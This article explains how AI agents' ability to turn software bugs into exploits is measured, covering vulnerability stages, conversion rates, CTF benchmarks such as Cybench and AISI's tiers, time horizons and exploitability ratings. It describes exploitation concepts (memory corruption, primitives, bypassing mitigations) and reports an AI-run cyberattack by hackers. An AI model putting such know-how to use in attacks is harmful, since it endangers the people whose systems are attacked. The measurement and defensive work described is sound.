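# Measuring how well AI agents turn software bugs into working attacks, with human exploit development as the precedent

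## From a software bug to a working attack

Exploit development means turning a software flaw into something an attacker can use. It is a different skill from finding flaws. A researcher who finds many flaws may be unable to exploit them, and specialists may spend years building attacks from flaws that other people found.

People in the security industry have long graded this second skill. Contest organisers score it, software companies pay bounties for it, brokers buy the working attacks it produces, and rating schemes rank flaws by how easily someone could exploit them. AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps without a person choosing each one) can now do some of the same work, and the people who test them need grades too. What those testers can learn from decades of grading human exploit work depends on a few terms that people use loosely even in technical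 papers, and on one percentage, the conversion rate, which is easy to misread even though it is simple to calculate.

### One memory error, stage by stage

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security rules. The textbook example is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside to hold data. Languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to check that the data fits, and if the programmer forgets, data that is too long runs past the end of the buffer into the memory next to it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI call these bugs "unforgivable" in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* (2025) because the ways to prevent them are well known. Buffer overflows are one kind of memory error, and Microsoft traced 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 to memory errors, according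 to NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023).

Suppose a program on a server reserves 64 bytes for a visitor's name and never checks the name's length. An attacker who notices the missing check has so far gained only that knowledge.

The attacker then sends a name that is far too long, and the program crashes. That input is a *proof of vulnerability*, which shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it. It only lets the attacker stop the program, though sometimes that is enough to cause harm. Crashing a program falls far short of controlling it, and *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) criticizes earlier tests of AI models for treating the two as the same.

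Next, the attacker wants to control the damage, so that the input changes one particular value or reveals a few bytes that the program should have kept private, rather than scrambling memory at random. A limited, repeatable power like this is called a *primitive*. Primitives vary widely in strength. One that reveals eight bytes beside the buffer may be of little use, while one that reads and writes anywhere in the program's memory puts the attacker close to a working attack. Exploit developers commonly use a weak primitive to get a stronger one, and much of the difficulty lies in doing this.

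The last stage is *arbitrary code execution*, in which the attacker runs code of their choice on the target with whatever access the program had. If the server program could read a customer database, the attacker now can too. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do something the attacker should not be able to do. Arbitrary code execution is usually the top grade in exploit tests.

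*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) sets out a staged model in which a memory attack starts from a triggered error and can end in several ways, only one of which is running the attacker's code. In another, the attacker alters stored data, such as the record of whether a user is an administrator, and the program acts on the altered data using only its own instructions. A test that accepts only code execution would score that attack as a failure.

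There is also a formal definition of an exploit, in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019). Let $V$ be the vulnerable program as its author wrote it, and $V\downarrow$ the compiled version that the machine runs. Let $A$ be the attacker's side of the interaction, let $C^S$ be any surrounding code that keeps to the rules of the source language, and let $B$ stand for behaviour. Then $A$ is an exploit of $V$ if no $C^S$ exists for which

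$$B(C^S[V]) \mapsto B(A[V\downarrow])$$

where the arrow means that the source-level behaviour corresponds to the compiled one. In plainer words, the attacker has made the running program behave in a way that nothing written within the rules of the language could have brought about. This captures why the work is hard, because the exploit developer builds with behaviour that the program's author never wrote down. But read literally it also takes in a bare crash from an overflow, if the rules of the language allow for no such crash. Anyone who wants to grade exploits therefore needs a further condition, that the attacker gains something, and has to say how much.

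### Why most bugs stop short

Many bugs cannot be turned into attacks. NSA describes memory errors that no attacker can exploit but that still give wrong results, slow a program down over time or crash it seemingly at random. How common such bugs are depends on the set examined. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI agents from real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and warned that success might be impossible on some of them. They later gave the research group Epoch AI a private estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of the bugs permit arbitrary code execution when the standard defences are off, which Epoch AI published in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that estimate, even a perfect exploit developer would fail on about a third of the set. Nobody can say exactly which bugs those are, because not every bug has a known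 working exploit to check against.

Other bugs yield a primitive that is too weak for a working attack. An overflow might reach only a single byte that the program never uses again, or the attacker might control when a write happens but not what it writes. Even then, "not exploitable" often means that nobody has managed to exploit the bug yet. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tried Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, both noted that it could combine several low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit.

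*Standard defences*, or mitigations, make a bug harder to exploit even while it remains unpatched. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who could redirect the program does not know where to send it. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside the address a function should return to, and the program detects an overflow by checking whether that value has changed. A sandbox limits what a program can access, so an attacker who takes it over can reach very little of the rest of the system.

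These defences act at different stages of an attack. A canary comes into play when the overflow corrupts memory. In the model of Szekeres and colleagues, address randomisation stops an attacker who has already corrupted the right value but doesn't know which address to put there, and a sandbox limits the harm after the attacker's code has begun to run. An attacker may therefore need to exploit several vulnerabilities in a row to get through a well-defended system. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of the attacks it tracked in 2025, mentions multiple attacks on mobile devices that needed three or more.

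None of these protections removes the bug. According to the NSA, a determined attacker can get past address randomisation and a companion defence that stops a machine from running data as code, but they make exploits much harder to develop and less likely to work. So a bug that is a serious danger on one machine can be a nuisance on another.

### Finding, reproducing, exploiting, attacking

News reports about AI and hacking tend to treat four activities as one. Finding a bug means locating a flaw that nobody had pointed out, either by reading the code or by fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Reproducing a bug means producing an input that triggers a flaw someone else has described. Exploiting a bug means building on that input until it gives the attacker a real gain. Using the exploit in a campaign means attacking actual victims with it,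 which also involves choosing them, getting into their systems, and doing something there that benefits the attacker.

An AI agent's ability at one stage, such as finding bugs, is weak evidence of its ability at another, such as building exploits. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not reach a similar conclusion about finding bugs. Reported vulnerabilities had risen sharply after the model's release, but so had spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The two skills do help each other. A working exploit proves that a suspected bug is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why users of Mythos Preview saw relatively few false alarms.

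In a case from February 2026, different parties carried out these activities. An autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a vulnerability in software made by BeyondTrust. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more within seven days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. The AI agent only found the bug in this case, but in November 2026 Google described an attack in which AI carried out something closer to the full sequence. Russian-speaking hackers had used an AI system to run what Google called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which left noisy traces, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first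 fully automated AI cyberattack*.

The BeyondTrust attackers had the advantage of a public disclosure to work from. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no fix yet, while an *N-day* has a public fix but remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed it. (Google's count of zero-days includes only flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. Charrier and colleagues list 90 of those for 2025.) With an N-day, someone else has already found the flaw, and the published fix shows roughly where it was. Greig writes that Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation during 2026 mainly to fast work on high-risk flaws rather than a flood of new zero-days, and that they suspect attackers find it easier to use AI on N-days than to discover zero-days with it.

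Only a small share of known bugs are ever used in real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security data company VulnCheck, counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of real-world exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4 per cent of the entries added over the same months to CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The rate was similar for bugs that people had found with the help of AI, at 14 out of 1,061. Google's count, as reported by Greig, was only 141, even though it covered the first eight months of the year. Part of the gap must come from different counting rules, because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to exploit, while Google's total seems to cover flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period.

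The 1.4 per cent figure reflects which bugs attackers chose to exploit and which of those attacks defenders noticed, so it does not measure how hard exploitation is. Attackers may never have seriously tried to exploit most of the other bugs, and those who already have a way in have little reason to build another.

### The conversion rate and the four choices behind it

Measuring difficulty or skill requires a person or an agent to try to exploit every bug in a known set. The *conversion rate* is the share of a stated set of vulnerabilities for which a person or an agent built a working exploit under stated conditions. Both the set and the conditions must be stated because changing either can change the rate. The table below uses invented numbers to show one imaginary agent's results on five versions of a test. In the starting version, the agent gets 100 bugs, each with a description and an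 input that crashes the program. The standard defences are off, and only arbitrary code execution counts as success. Each later row changes one thing about the starting version.

| Version of the test | Successes | Bugs in the set | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Leave out 40 bugs that cannot lead to code execution | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Give the agent only the source code | 8 | 100 | 8% |
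| Turn the standard defences on | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Accept a primitive that reads memory as a success | 35 | 100 | 35% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. Someone who saw the 5 per cent in one announcement and the 35 per cent in another would probably conclude that the figures described two different agents, or the same agent before and after a large improvement.

The choices also interact. If the tester accepted a crash alone as success in the starting version, the agent could score 100 per cent by returning the input it was given. Time, money and the number of attempts are also part of what the agent is given, and more of any of them can raise the success rate.

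Published tests of AI agents differ in all four respects. ExploitGym includes bugs that may be impossible to exploit, whereas Lee and Brumley chose bugs in a browser engine, each known or strongly suspected to allow code execution. Lee and Brumley leave the defences on and give the agent the published fix. Wang and colleagues withhold the fix by default, supply a crashing input, and turn the defences off for their main comparison. In CVE-Bench, a test on web applications, OpenAI gives its models neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. CyberGym counts a crash as success, provided that the same input does not crash the repaired program. Contests usually judge success by a flag, a secret string that only a successful attacker can read. Wang and colleagues also use a flag, but require the agent to reach it through the bug it was given rather than an easier one nearby. Lee and Brumley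 give credit for 16 separate steps on the way to control.

Epoch AI had to put results from all these tests on a common scale, and a single choice in doing so can change a score considerably. For ExploitGym, it assumed that only 65 per cent of the bugs allow code execution, so it treated 65 per cent as the maximum score. An agent with working exploits for 13 per cent of the bugs would therefore score 20 per cent instead of 13.

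## Capture-the-flag contests and the AI tests built on them

Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) avoid the problem of unexploitable bugs, because the organisers write each challenge to have a solution. Hackers have played them since the 1990s. Researchers used challenges from these contests to test whether language models could hack, since the challenges came with an automatic check for success and a record of how human teams had done.

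### How a contest scores hacking

In the usual format, organisers publish a board of challenges and teams solve as many as they can before time runs out. Each challenge hides a secret string, called the flag, which a team that solves the challenge submits to the contest's website. The website awards the points immediately if the flag is correct, so nobody has to read the team's exploit to judge whether it works. But because the website checks only the flag, a team that finds a shortcut the organisers overlooked gets the same points as a team that did the intended work.

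*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) lists six categories that the challenges usually fall into: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. Exploitation, which players call "pwn", is the category closest to the memory errors described earlier. Web challenges often end in a working exploit too, but a forensics challenge may only require recovering data from a disk. A CTF score therefore combines exploit development with several other skills, and a model could do quite well overall while failing every exploitation challenge.

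Contests set points in two main ways. Some organisers fix the value of each challenge before the event, so they have to guess how hard it will be. Others lower the value as more teams solve it. For example, a challenge might start at 500 points and drop to 100 by its fiftieth solve. This reduces the value of a challenge that turns out to be easier than the organisers expected, but it also makes the value depend on who entered. The same challenge might stay near 500 points at a small student event and fall to 100 at one full of professionals.

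A third measure is the first-solve time, which is how long it took the first team to submit the flag. It records actual human work in hours and minutes rather than points, but it is the time of the fastest team, not of a typical expert. First-solve times from different contests are also not directly comparable. The first team might have been one person or twenty people working in parallel, and they might have started on the challenge straight away or spent half a day on others first. The time will also be longer if the strongest teams skipped the contest.

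### Cybench, from eleven minutes to near-perfect scores

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford built Cybench from 40 challenges from four contests held between 2022 and 2024. To get a wide range of difficulty, they used how long the first team took to solve each challenge, which ran from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Each task came with a script that solves it, so they could confirm it was still solvable after they moved it into their own test environment. The model worked on a Linux machine, entering commands and reading the output until it submitted a flag or ran out of turns.

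Cybench tested eight models on 40 tasks. Without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most, at seven (17.5 per cent), and GPT-4o solved five. No model solved a task that had taken the first human team to solve it longer than 11 minutes. Of the tasks at or below 11 minutes, 73 per cent were solved by at least one model. This sharp cut-off is good evidence that human solve times predicted what those models would find difficult.

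Because agents scored zero on so many tasks, Zhang and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, with the flag as the last question. On one task, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the flag. The questions gave partial credit and also served as hints. With these hints, three attempts and a more flexible way of using the terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task that took the first human team to solve it 2 hours and 3 minutes.

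The 11-minute limit was partly due to the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, a budget and instructions. In the main runs, a model had one attempt of at most 15 turns and could see only the last three. An agent that sees only three turns of its work will struggle with a problem that took people all day, however well it understands cryptography. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models three attempts each and switched to the more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unaided score rose from 17.5 to 20 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5 to 10.

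Scores stayed low for most of 2024 and then climbed quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the top score rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, gives roughly the same figure for Claude Opus 4.5, on a single attempt per task. By June 2026 Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April, "essentially saturates" Cybench. A test is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates strong systems. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, reported in November 2026 that scores above 80 per cent had become routine on Cybench and similar leaderboards, for both open and closed models.

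NYU CTF Bench appeared at about the same time as Cybench and takes its tasks from CSAW, a contest run by New York University students. Its difficulty ratings are the points that the organisers assigned in advance. Zhang and colleagues matched one of its top-rated tasks to a Cybench task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes, so its hardest tasks were probably easier than Cybench's. OpenAI uses a filtered subset of the benchmark to test its own models and, according to Epoch AI, counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model with a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 93 per cent chance of being credited with it. Cybench leaderboard scores are averages over single attempts, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's scores.

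### AISI's four tiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" task suits someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. An "apprentice" task requires roughly one to three years of security experience, a "practitioner" task three to ten, and an "expert" task more than ten. These labels are easier to understand than points, but they depend on a judgement of what people with a given amount of experience can do, and ten years in web security may not help much with a reverse-engineering task.

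AISI's full suite has 96 tasks, 70 of which it uses to compare models over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides those 70 into 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. With only 8 expert tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one of them raises the score for that tier by 12.5 percentage points.

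No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI averaged the results of five runs per task and let the model use up to 50 million tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. UC Today noted that Mythos Preview scored above 85 per cent on the apprentice tier but that other leading models were close behind, so the easier tasks no longer distinguished much between stronger and weaker models.

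In the summer of 2026 AISI used the tiers to measure how far open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, lagged behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on all four tiers, four months after those two came out. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that the smaller gap might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since jumped ahead.

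### Turning a score into human hours

METR, a research non-profit, popularised another way to express such results for software engineering. It asks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time, and the answer is the model's *time horizon*. The researchers collect tasks of many lengths, find or estimate how long each takes a person, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance $p$ that the model solves a task which takes a person time $t$ is

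$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln t)}}$$

Here $a$ is higher for a stronger model, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50 per cent at $t_{50}=e^{a/b}$, which is the usual time horizon. A tester who wants more reliability can use the 80 per cent horizon instead, which is $t_{80}=t_{50}\times 4^{-1/b}$. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of three hours, the 80 per cent horizon is 45 minutes if $b$ is 1 and about 11 minutes if $b$ is 0.5.

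Three sets of estimates for security tasks have used this approach. Sean Peters published the earliest in June 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, followed in 2026 with a dataset of 291 tasks, which Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 452*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presents the third set, from AISI.

| Study | Where the human times came from | Success level | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
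|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Largely AI-assisted estimates, anchored to first-solve times | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes for the best models |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals | 50% | 5.7 months for models since 2024 | 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

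The doubling times agree fairly well, but the horizons do not. Peters's figure of 6 minutes dates from June 2025, and Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 3 hours, came out in February 2026. For progress alone to explain that gap, horizons would have had to double five times, or about every seven weeks, which is much faster than either study found. Most of the difference must therefore come from the method. Peters ran each model once per task, and all of his longer tasks came from contests. He also accepted, in the comments on his original write-up, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, that first-solve times are hard to compare with other human times, and that relying on them might help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. If the fastest of several hundred teams solves a task in 10 minutes, an ordinary professional working alone might need an hour, but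 a model that solves it would be credited with only a 10-minute task.

A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use, which headlines tend to leave out. Lyptus Research's three-hour figures assume two million tokens per task. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed more tokens.

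AISI has the opposite problem, because few of its tasks are still hard enough for the newest models. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without that limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Because AISI has few timed human runs for those six tasks and no task longer than 12 hours, it can tell that both models beat the earlier trend but not by how much. The earlier trend looks more robust, since leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

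Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that security tasks follow the same pattern. If they do, part of the rapid growth in 2025, when horizons were still in minutes, came from crossing a range where longer tasks were barely harder.

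### How nearly perfect scores hid a difference

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking. Axios, in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. The two were also close on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview in 3.

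Epoch AI's June review reached a different conclusion using its Cyber-ECI, an index that combines scores from different tests. On this index, GPT-5.5 was only about 3 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 1 to 5 months), while Mythos Preview's lead was 7 months (3 to 13 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at building exploits.

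It gives two reasons why the gap was hard to see. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. A newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs when AISI tested it, against 3 for GPT-5.5 in the same report. Second, many of the benchmarks used to compare the models were nearly saturated, so a model that could solve much harder problems could not score much higher. A benchmark can be saturated in practice below 100 per cent, because a few tasks usually contain mistakes that make success impossible or a matter of luck. Large differences appeared once ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out, two tests of exploit building on real software that were far from saturated.

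The index has weaknesses too. Epoch AI read some of the scores off published charts and took others from the companies' own reports. Most of the benchmarks also measure some form of offence, so they probably share some blind spots. Still, the episode suggests that similar scores near the maximum don't necessarily mean similar ability.

### Are contests a fair stand-in?

Harder challenges could fix saturation, but the other objections to CTFs concern the kind of work they involve. A contest challenge is usually a small program that someone wrote to be broken in a weekend, while a browser or an operating system has millions of lines of code, almost all of them irrelevant to any given bug. Contestants also know that a solution exists, so a contest never tests whether they can decide when to give up, as someone working on a real bug must. AISI says that even its expert tasks test a single skill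 in isolation, while a real attack strings dozens of steps together across many machines. RAND adds in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests of attack alone leave out whatever AI does for defenders.

Answers can also leak into training data. After a contest, players and organisers post write-ups that explain how to solve the challenges, and a model that has read them may be recalling a solution rather than working one out. Results on NYU CTF Bench gave an early hint of this. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude 3 beat the median human score on challenges from CSAW's 2022 finals but scored nothing on those from 2023, which came after its training data ended. However, the 2023 set may also have been harder, and the comparison covers only one model and two sets of challenges. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks, and nearly all of the successes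 they could check were on tasks newer than the model's training data. The tasks no longer have that protection, because they all date from 2024 or earlier and the benchmark's code and data are public.

Leaked answers probably don't explain most of the rise in scores. AISI's suite was closed to outsiders, at least when Zhang and colleagues described it in 2024, and models went from solving none of its expert tasks to solving most of them within about a year. Agents have also done well in live contests, where no solutions have been published yet. But there is no good way to tell from a particular Cybench score how much of it comes from memory.

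The case for contests is mostly practical. A flag is easy to check and leaves little room for dispute, whereas grading exploits for real software may require an expert or another AI model to decide whether the agent used the right bug. The challenges run on modest computers, and because they have known solutions, a failure can be blamed on the agent, provided that the test works. They also come with records of how long people took to solve them, which almost no collection of real bugs has. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen challenges are an effective proxy for real hacking, and some of theirs involve vulnerabilities from real software. Flags can also be used with real software, as in Google's kernelCTF and v8CTF programmes, which pay for working exploits.

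This tradeoff was reasonable for the models of 2024, because an agent that could not solve a small puzzle that took people 15 minutes was very unlikely to break into a modern browser. A low CTF score was therefore strong evidence that a model could not do serious exploit work. Now that scores are high, people want to infer that models can do this work, but a high score has never been equally strong evidence of that.

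### What happened when AI agents entered the contests

AI developers began entering live contests in earnest in 2025. Anthropic reported in *cyber competitions* that Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges at picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, in March and came 297th of 10,460 teams. That placed it in the top 3 per cent of all teams and the top 5 per cent of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge.

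Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions and practice machines, held a contest between AI agents and people that spring, and the number of human teams in it is even less certain. Anthropic writes that Claude placed 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI entrants. CyLab Academy, in *Skill or Shortcut*, counts 403 human teams. Anthropic's count may leave out teams that signed up but never scored. 30th place is in the top fifth by Anthropic's count and the top tenth by CyLab Academy's. CyLab Academy also reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges and that the best of them finished just outside the top 20.

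Palisade Research ran two tournaments in which AI agents beat most of their human opponents, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. One entrant spent about 500 hours building its system, and another spent just 17 hours refining instructions for existing models. Beating most human opponents is a low standard in an open contest, since many people enter casually and leave early.

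The NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 shows that AI's measured advantage depends heavily on which teams are compared. Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams that used AI and teams that did not. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 per cent of teams. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

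AI had made less of a difference at the hardest contests. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, 2026) reports that players at DEF CON, one of the most prestigious contests, solved two challenges with substantial help from language models in August 2025 and found the models of little use on the rest. By December, AI agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at another hard contest, hxp, without human help. As of April 2026, Include Security still thought that AI could not solve most challenges at either event on its own. Those challenges decide the contest, because a challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, and the ones that every team's agent can solve end up worth very little.

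Ordinary contests fared worse. In *ritsec 2026*, the organiser sylvie describes the 2026 DiceCTF qualifying round as something of a breaking point, because many players felt that nobody could place well without giving at least some of the work to AI. In *the ctf scene is dead*, kabir argues that the scoreboard now depends on who can afford to run enough agents for long enough, and that it isn't even a good measure of skill with AI, since most of the software for running agents in a contest is freely available. OtterSec worries in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the volunteers who write challenges have little reason to design one that teaches something if entrants pass it straight to a model.

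RAND's work with human participants supports the players' sense of how fast this happened. Its harder CTF challenges were very difficult for novices and technical users who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now finds that people with no security expertise can solve all of them using AI agents. A contest result that used to be evidence of years of practice may now show only that the player used a suitable AI agent.

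The strongest teams adopted agents quickly too. Pogorelec writes that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had registered an agent account. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2 per cent of all flags, but this is presumably a minimum for AI's share, because a person can submit a flag that an AI found. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, down from 26 hours in 2024. Hack The Box does not attribute the change to AI, because the challenges and entrants were also different.

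Organisers have responded in different ways. The students who run LakeCTF at the Swiss university EPFL banned AI from their ten-team final, and EPFL quotes them as being surprised by how much the players liked the ban. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had used little AI and gave those that did a separate scoreboard without prizes. The university contest iCTF instead added "agentic challenges", according to the ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).

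This affects AI testing because the human times come from contests. *The Death of the CTF*, which Security Boulevard published in March 2026, analyses first-solve times on 423 Hack The Box machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. The times fell by about 16 per cent a year, which would leave them at less than a quarter of their starting level by the end, with an extra drop after language models became available. The decline began well before people could get much help from AI, so better tools, more practice and more players probably explain much of it. First-solve times were therefore never a fixed measure of difficulty, and those from open contests in 2026 may not be human times at all. Researchers who want new human times will have to pay experts to work under observation, as AISI has done for some of its tasks, or use times from contests that keep AI out, such as LakeCTF.

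## Exploitability ratings, bounties and exploit prices

Contests measure human effort on puzzles. For bugs in real software, the security industry has mostly relied on exploitability ratings, which help administrators decide what to patch first, and on bounties and exploit prices. These measures are tempting as human baselines for AI agents because, unlike solve times, they exist for thousands of real bugs.

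### Microsoft's forecast for each bug

Microsoft has published an Exploitability Index with its monthly security updates since October 2008. The current version has four levels, and Microsoft bases each rating on how costly and reliable an exploit would be and on recent attacker behavior.

| Level | How hard an exploit would be | What attackers have done |
|---|---|---|
| 0, exploitation detected | Not relevant | Someone has already exploited this bug |
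| 1, exploitation more likely | An attacker could exploit the bug consistently | Attackers have exploited this type of bug before |
| 2, exploitation less likely | Building the exploit would take expertise or precise timing, or its results would vary | No recent trend of attacks on this type of bug |
| 3, exploitation unlikely | An attacker might trigger the bug, but with limited effect | No known attacks on this type of bug |

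The index was originally closer to a pure measure of how difficult a bug was to exploit. Microsoft gave a bug the top rating if "consistent exploit code" was likely, meaning that an attacker could run the exploit repeatedly and expect the same result each time. The current levels also depend on whether attackers tend to exploit that type of bug, so a bug that is easy to exploit but of a type they have ignored doesn't clearly belong in any level.

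The rating also depends on which version of the software Microsoft is rating. Microsoft (2011) acknowledged complaints that the index gave too little weight to newer defences. A bug could get the highest rating because it was easy to exploit on Windows XP, even if address randomisation made it much harder to exploit on Windows 7. Microsoft responded by rating the newest version separately from the older ones. The current index again uses a single rating, based on the highest risk on any affected version, so a "1" may apply to a ten-year-old system rather than the one a tester is using.

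Microsoft corrects a rating if new information arrives in the first month, but not after that, because most customers have already decided what to patch. If an AI agent builds a reliable exploit six months later for a bug rated "less likely", the rating doesn't change. Level 2 ratings seem especially likely to become outdated in this way, since they partly assume that the necessary expertise is scarce.

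### What CVSS and EPSS add

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Version 4 also rates exploit maturity, meaning how far anyone is known to have got with exploiting the bug. "Unreported" means no known public exploit code, no reported attack and no public tool that makes an attack easier, according to CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*. "Proof-of-Concept" means that exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack or such a tool. "Attacked" means that someone has reported an attack, such a tool, or both.

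A fourth value, "Not Defined", is for cases where the scorer lacks reliable information. CVSS treats it as equivalent to "Attacked", the worst case, according to the specification text in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*. That is sensible for someone deciding what to patch, but it means that a high score is not evidence that anybody has exploited the bug. A difficult bug that a specialist has written about can also have a higher maturity value than an easy one that nobody has looked at.

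CVSS has a separate measure of difficulty, "attack complexity", which is high if an attacker has to get around defences such as address randomisation. But it has only two values, low and high, so it can't distinguish a bug that takes an expert two days to exploit from one that takes two months.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, using data about the bug and about past attacks. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams that also maintains CVSS, publishes the scores.

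Risk Based Prioritization's *Microsoft Exploitability Index*, a guide for people who manage patches, compares the two systems on five bugs from 2023 that Microsoft had marked as exploited. EPSS gave two of them, in Word and in the web protocol HTTP/2, a probability above 50 per cent. It gave a bug in WordPad 0.3 per cent and one in a Windows streaming service 0.05 per cent. These low scores may still be correct, because about three in every thousand bugs with a 0.3 per cent chance of attack should be attacked, and the guide chose bugs that attackers had already used. But someone who took EPSS as a measure of feasibility would have concluded that the streaming service bug was nearly impossible to exploit, when attackers already had a working exploit.

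### Predicting which bugs will get an exploit

Ideally, people testing AI agents would have a rating that predicts whether a skilled person could build an exploit, whether or not anyone uses it. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu et al., 2021) came closer to this, and was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Its metric estimates the chance that someone will develop a *functional exploit*, one that achieves the vulnerability's full security impact.

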